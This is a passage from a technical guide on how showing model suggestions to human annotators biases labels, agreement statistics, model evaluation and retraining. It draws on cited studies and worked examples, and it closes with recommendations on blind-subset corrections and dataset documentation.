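Disagreement also shows which items are ambiguous. In a test described in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowd workers labelled ten texts on which language models agreed most and ten on which they agreed least. Two randomly drawn answers to the same text were 14 percentage points more likely to differ if the text had divided the models. They were also 10 points more likely to differ if the text had divided an earlier set of human annotators than if those annotators had been unanimous. A project can use such splits to find unclear guidelines or choose items for discussion,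 but a shared hint can lead annotators to agree on an ambiguous text.

Some disagreement between annotators is just inconsistency, though, and losing it would do no harm. In the study of social influence techniques, the average alpha between a person's own first and second labels was only 0.44. But people agreed with themselves more than with each other, which suggests that some of their differences were stable. A project can estimate both the inconsistency and the stable differences by asking a few blind annotators to label the same items twice, some weeks apart.

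### What to report

A single agreement figure for hinted labels is almost impossible to interpret. A project should report three, all from the same items: agreement between two blind annotators, between two hinted annotators, and between one blind and one hinted annotator. Here is what the copying example predicts for each, with annotators who are right 75% of the time alone and copy 60% of hints:

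| Kappa between | Model right 75% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Two blind annotators | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two hinted annotators | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| One blind and one hinted annotator | 0.25 | 0.37 |

The third row is the most informative because blind annotators can't copy a hint they haven't seen. If hinted annotators agree more with each other but no more with blind annotators, the hint has probably made their labels more similar but not more accurate. If they also agree more with blind annotators, their labels have probably become more accurate.

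However, annotators who see hints can agree more with blind annotators while becoming less accurate. This happens when the model and the blind annotators make the same mistakes, such as taking sarcastic comments literally, and the hints spread those mistakes. If the task has correct answers, the project should also check both groups against trusted labels.

All this requires at least two blind and two hinted annotators per item, though a random sample of a few hundred items may be enough. The margin of error should come from resampling whole items, because votes on the same item aren't independent. For example, Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers and tested whether their ten judges preferred the better ones. The result was significant in 79% of the samples when they counted all 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when they counted each pair once.

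A project that displays confidence scores should also report agreement separately for each range of scores. Within a range, the raw percentage is more useful than kappa alone. For example, where the model nearly always predicts "not toxic", two annotators might each use "toxic" 5% of the time and agree on 94% of comments. Chance agreement would be 90.5%, so kappa would be only 0.37, and agreement would look poor. Comparing blind and hinted annotators within the same range avoids this misreading.

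People may copy the hint more when the model seems sure, as Zhang's workers did, but agreement won't necessarily rise most on high-scoring items, because blind annotators often agree on those already. Suppose people and the model are each right on 95% of high-scoring comments and 65% of low-scoring ones, with independent errors. If people copy 80% of the high-scoring hints and 40% of the low-scoring ones, agreement rises by about six percentage points on the high-scoring comments and seven on the low-scoring ones.

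The result changes if the model is overconfident. If the annotators and the model are each right on only 75% of the comments that the model scores at 95% confidence, the same amount of copying raises agreement on those comments by 24 points. They would then have both a high score and high agreement, so the project team would have little reason to review them.

Nobody appears to have published how agreement between annotators varies with the displayed score. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing the model's confidence might reduce the convergence they observed, perhaps because people would copy doubtful labels less, but they didn't test this. Trainees in the study by He and colleagues saw a probability for every scan, and Jain's raters saw a score beside many of the sentences, so both teams may already have the data to calculate agreement at different scores.

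## Using hinted labels to test or train a model

When a project tests a model on labels that the model's own hints influenced, it is partly comparing the model with itself. This is why GPT-4's F1 rose in Schroeder's experiment even though its answers stayed the same. Another model tested on the same labels benefits less, or not at all, so the model that gave the hints can score higher even if it is worse.

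Suppose model A is right on 80% of comments, model B on 90%, and blind annotators on 90%, with two possible labels and independent errors. A matches the blind labels on 74% of comments ($0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1$), and B matches them on 82%. Now suppose the annotators see A's label and copy it half the time. A's score rises to 87%, B's falls to 78%, and the better model trails by nine points. In general,

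$$\text{score of A} = a + (1-a)s_A \qquad\qquad \text{score of B} = am + (1-a)s_B$$

Here $a$ is the share of hints that annotators copy, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' scores on blind labels, and $m$ is the share of items on which the two models agree. In the example, A overtakes B once annotators copy more than about 24% of A's hints. If the models share many mistakes, $m$ can be larger than $s_B$, and B's score then rises too.

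### Two parsers and three sets of labels

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gave the clearest demonstration of this effect. It used two parsers, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence. A parser links each word to the word it depends on and names the relation between them. In "you need help", for example, "help" depends on "need" as its direct object. The labelled attachment score is the percentage of words for which both the link and the relation match the reference labels.

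Five trained students worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English, in roles that the researchers assigned at random for each sentence. One student labelled the sentence from scratch and another corrected that student's work. A third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. Nobody making corrections knew whether the labels came from a person or a program. The researchers then scored both parsers on all three sets of labels:

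| Reference labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made, then corrected | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Turbo's output, then corrected | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| RBG's output, then corrected | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The parsers tie on the human-made labels, and each scores higher than the other on labels that began as its own output. Each also scores higher on the other's labels than on the human-made ones, as the formula predicts. Turbo's rise from 82.29 to 89.16 corresponds to students copying 39% of its labels. At that rate, and with the parsers agreeing on 87.34% of words, RBG should score about 84.1 on the same labels, close to its actual 84.86.

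The higher scores would have been fair if the parsers had avoided mistakes that the students made. To check this, the fifth student judged the versions without knowing their sources. Where the human-made and parser-based labels differed, judges preferred the human-made ones 57% to 64% of the time, and the preference was statistically significant in five of the six comparisons. The judges had trained with the other students and may have shared their habits, which could have slightly favoured the human-made labels.

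Most of the harm came from mistakes that only one parser made. Judges preferred the human-made alternative 74% to 85% of the time when a student had approved a label that only one parser produced, but only 52% to 58% of the time when both parsers had produced it. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people check the labels on which several parsers agree and label the rest from scratch. They didn't test this scheme, and it would leave shared mistakes in the reference labels, which would raise all the parsers' scores.

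Both parsers are now obsolete, but the study design is still useful. A project choosing between two current models can have people label a few hundred items blind, have others correct each model's output on the same items, and score both models on all three sets of labels. If each model scores best on its own corrected output, the project should compare them only on the blind labels.

### Search results and citations

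*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) analysed 77 sets of search results from 19 teams in the 2024 round of TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems run by the US standards agency NIST. Assessors graded passages from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). They graded 27 topics without help. For another 29, GPT-4o first removed the passages it rated irrelevant, but the assessors did not see its grades for the rest. For 30 more, GPT-4o removed passages in the same way, and assessors saw the remaining ones grouped by its grades.

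The researchers ranked the search systems twice, by the assessors' grades and by GPT-4o's, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. These figures use a measure that rewards systems for putting the most relevant passages near the top of their first 20 results:

| Assessors' conditions | Tau, all topics combined | Tau, average of single topics |
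|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| Passages removed, grades hidden | 0.885 | 0.616 |
| Passages removed, grades shown | 0.867 | 0.718 |

Within single topics, the assessors' ranking was closest to GPT-4o's when they saw its grades (0.718, up from 0.616). The rankings combined over 30 topics were no closer, perhaps because shifts in different directions cancelled out. But each condition covered different topics, which the assessors had chosen themselves. The single-topic rise could also be chance, because the figures moved by about 0.09 in either direction when the researchers recalculated them on random samples of two-thirds of the topics.

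The study can't show whether seeing the grades changed the ranking of systems, because no topic had both assisted and unassisted grades. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls the uncritical approval of model labels the "rubber-stamp effect" and recommends measuring it by comparing results under fully manual labels with results under human-verified ones.

Tau can also stay high when hinted labels favour a single system. Seventy-seven systems form 2,926 pairs. If the hints lifted one system from tenth place to first, only nine pairs would change order, and tau would fall by about 0.006. *Judging the Judges* (2025) warns of "circular evaluation", for example when the same language model ranks and labels the documents. It describes a TREC 2024 entry that consistently scored higher on fully automatic labels than on manual ones.

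*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) similarly warns that such a test confuses real improvements with the model's preferences. However, the model may not favor everything a language model writes. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro showed no strong bias towards documents that a language model had rewritten.

In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), assessors judged whether a cited passage supported a sentence fully, partly or not at all. Their labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% when they saw its label, though the two conditions again used different topics. The 45 systems ranked similarly under human and GPT-4o labels in both conditions, with tau above 0.79.

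### Translations with the errors already marked

*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) compared labelling with and without AI assistance on the same 13 German versions of a set of English texts, 12 by machine systems and one by people. Professional translators marked the errors in each segment and then scored it from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, GPT-4 had already marked errors, and the translators could remove, change or add marks.

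Translators assisted by GPT-4 ended with 1.63 marked errors per segment, close to GPT-4's 1.51 and far above the 0.45 that people marked without help. They also gave lower scores, averaging 76.7 instead of 81.8, although GPT-4 never suggested a score. The correlation between two annotators' scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53. Even so, scores for whole systems matched earlier expert ratings about equally well with and without assistance.

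Zouhar and colleagues conclude that automation bias was low. In some test segments, they damaged the translation and left the damage unmarked. Assisted translators marked it 71% of the time, compared with 56% for unassisted ones, so the assisted translators were still reading the text. But this test covers only errors that GPT-4 missed, and is weak evidence of whether translators removed its false marks.

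The researchers also found that assisted rankings were more stable. With 40 segments, the order of two systems matched the order from the full data 92.4% of the time, compared with 90.3% without assistance. They present this as a way to save money on annotation, but their argument assumes that the method doesn't favour any system. A biased ranking can also be stable. GPT-4's marks alone scored 93.1% on the same test.

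That assumption is doubtful here, because the assisted translators ranked a GPT-4 translation system first, and it also came first in GPT-4's own marks. Zouhar and colleagues treat this as a sign of bias, though GPT-4 may have translated best. They suggest taking the marks from two different models and advise against using such labels to test automatic measures of translation quality.

### When people and the model share a bias

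Projects also use human labels to decide whether a model can replace annotators. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a test for this in *ALTRA-TEST*. It repeatedly draws a sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and recalculates agreement. The model passes if the fall in agreement is reliably no more than a tenth of the human disagreement. If human agreement is 0.25, disagreement is 0.75 and the permitted fall is 0.075.

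The researchers simulated 200 items with known answers, using some models that were more accurate than the people and some that were less accurate. The more accurate models passed 98% of the time and the less accurate ones about 1%. When each item had one tempting wrong answer, which people and models chose in half of their mistakes, the rates were 100% and 2%. When only the people had this bias, the rates were 91% and 2%.

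These results are reassuring about one kind of shared bias, a tendency to choose the same wrong answer. In the simulation, though, people and models still made their mistakes independently, while a hint leads people to make mistakes on the same items as the model. Suppose two labels are equally common, annotators are right 75% of the time, and the model is right only 60% of the time. Ignoring sampling error, agreement comes out like this:

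| Annotators | Three people | Two people and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Copying 30% of the model's hints | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The model fails the test on blind labels, because agreement falls by 0.10, and passes easily on hinted ones. Agreement among the annotators is 0.25 in both cases, so checking it would not reveal the problem. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that the model shares with the annotators. A project should therefore run the test only on blind labels.

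### From a confident mistake to a more confident model

A model trained on hinted labels can also learn the current model's mistakes. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to its labels for 1,000 sarcastic comments and is right on 800. Annotators keep all the right labels and accept 180 of the 200 wrong ones, so the final labels match the model's on 980 comments. A calibration check against these labels would show 98% accuracy at 95% confidence, and the model would seem slightly underconfident even though its true accuracy is 80%. Correcting its confidence scores to fit these labels would raise them further.

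Retraining can have the same effect. Training a classifier usually means minimising the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the label in the data. If the model can't tell which of these comments it gets wrong, that average is lowest when its confidence equals the share of labels that match its answers:

$$\text{new confidence} = r + (1-r)w$$

Here $r$ is the model's true accuracy and $w$ is the share of its wrong labels that end up in the data. In the example, this gives $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9$, or 98%. If blind annotators had repeated the model's mistake on 50 of the 200 comments, confidence would have come down to 85%. If the higher score persuades annotators to accept more mistakes next time, confidence rises again. A project that accepts high-scoring labels without review sets $w$ to 1, which pushes confidence towards 100%.

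Researchers have measured the first parts of this loop. Models make confident mistakes, as Jev did on empathy. Workers in Zhang's study followed high-scoring suggestions more often, and workers in the street-scene experiment by Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues edited boxes less often when colours marked the boxes as certain.

The last part, in which accepted mistakes make a retrained model more confident, is an inference from how training works. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues say that labelling errors compound over rounds of retraining, but they did not retrain their model. They also describe a beneficial loop, likewise an inference, in which better labels improve the model's uncertainty estimates, which then guide annotators better. This loop depends on the estimates being good at the start, so they recommend introducing the colours only after training a first model on good labels.

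Some labelling errors don't pass to the next model. Three of the researchers redrew the boxes in all 97 images from the experiment, because the public dataset's labels were imprecise and had missed many partly hidden cars. The dataset's original boxes overlapped the new ones by 84.7% on average, and boxes from a model trained on the same dataset overlapped them by 86.9%. Random errors in drawing boxes probably averaged out during training, although the model had also learned from other images. Mistakes that many annotators copy from one model don't average out, because they are all in the same direction.

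The loop could be especially strong for preference labels, which record which of two outputs a person likes better. Developers use these labels to train reward models, which predict people's preferences and are used to train other models. People agree very little on preference labels. In the datasets that Omar and colleagues tested, agreement was 0.28 for text responses, 0.12 for images, 0.04 for videos and 0.01 for synthetic speech. If annotators saw an AI's opinion of two images and their agreement was 0.5, most of that agreement would probably come from the AI, and a reward model trained on their labels would largely learn the AI's preferences.

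This is also an inference, based on how little people agree without help. A direct test would be to train one reward model on blind preferences and another on hinted preferences for the same pairs, then compare how well they predict new blind preferences.

### Correcting the results with a blind subset

A project that already has hinted labels can correct its overall figures by collecting blind labels for a random subset. Suppose annotators saw hints for 10,000 comments and labeled 40% of them toxic. Other workers then label a random 500 blind. In that subset, 41% of the comments have a hinted label of toxic and 31% have a blind label of toxic. The hints appear to have added 10 percentage points, so the corrected rate for the full set is $40 - (41 - 31)$, or 30%.

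To calculate the margin of error, the project needs to know how many labels differ in each direction. Suppose 14% of the 500 comments are toxic only in the hinted labels and 4% only in the blind ones. The standard error of the corrected rate is then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.14 + 0.04 - 0.10^2}{500}} = 0.019$$

or 1.9 percentage points. Using only the 500 blind labels would give an estimate of 31% with a standard error of 2.1 points. The 10,000 hinted labels therefore add only about as much precision as 90 more blind ones. The gain is small because the correction still rests on 500 comparisons, and the two kinds of label differ so often (on 18% of comments) that the differences vary almost as much as the blind labels themselves.

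This calculation is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 for combining many model predictions with a few trusted labels. Giving the hinted labels less weight makes the estimate more precise. The best weight is the covariance between hinted and blind labels divided by the variance of the hinted labels, here 0.59. The estimate becomes $31 + 0.59 \times (40 - 41)$, or 30.4%, with a standard error of 1.6 points, the same precision as an estimate from about 800 blind labels.

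Either version works only if the subset is random. If a project collects blind labels only for doubtful comments, it will measure the hint's effect only on those comments. The blind annotators should also follow the same guidelines as the annotators who see hints, and should not have seen the model's hints recently.

The correction adjusts overall rates but doesn't identify which of the other 9,500 labels are wrong, so it can't clean a training set. For testing models, the simplest solution is to score them on the blind labels alone, though comparing similar models takes more than 500 such labels. Suppose one model is three percentage points more accurate than another, and on 15% of items exactly one of them matches the blind label. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 1,300 blind-labeled items.

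Blind labels serve as a reference, but they can be wrong too. In Berzak's study, two human annotations of the same 300 newspaper sentences, produced and corrected separately, had a labelled attachment score of only 90.33 against each other. Upadhyay and colleagues describe an unaided assessor who gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage for the question "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast". GPT-4o rated the passage irrelevant, and the researchers agreed with GPT-4o.

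Thakur and colleagues had another person re-judge a sample of the cases where an assessor and GPT-4o disagreed. When the assessor had worked without a hint, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. This shows that when a blind label differs from a model's label, the model isn't always wrong. It doesn't show that GPT-4o was better overall, because the sample contained only disagreements and the study used a single extra judge.

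The corrected 30% therefore estimates the share of all 10,000 comments that blind workers would have labeled toxic. If the hints helped annotators notice toxic comments that the blind workers missed, the correction removes a real improvement. To check for this, the project can ask an expert to judge the 90 comments on which the two labels differ, without saying which group gave which label. The expert won't see comments that both groups mislabeled.

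### What the documentation should disclose

People who download a dataset can't make any of these corrections unless they know how the hints entered it. They also need to know which model supplied the hints, so that they can avoid testing that model, or others built on it, against the hinted labels. The documentation should give:

- the exact version of the model, the prompt, and how the project calculated and corrected the confidence scores
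- everything annotators saw, including any grouping or ordering by the model's answers, and any items that the model removed beforehand
- whether the hint appeared before or after the first answer, and the dates of the work
- which annotators saw hints, what the instructions said about the model's accuracy, and whether the same people also gave blind labels
- a marker on every label showing whether it is blind, hinted or accepted from the model without review, with the first answer and the displayed hint where they exist

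For the 10,000 comments above, a short version might read: "Sixty crowd workers labelled these comments in May 2026. They saw the model's label and confidence score beside each comment before answering. The scores were uncorrected token probabilities. The model version and prompt are in the data files. Twelve other workers, who never saw a hint, labelled a random 500 of the comments. Their answers are in the column 'blind'."
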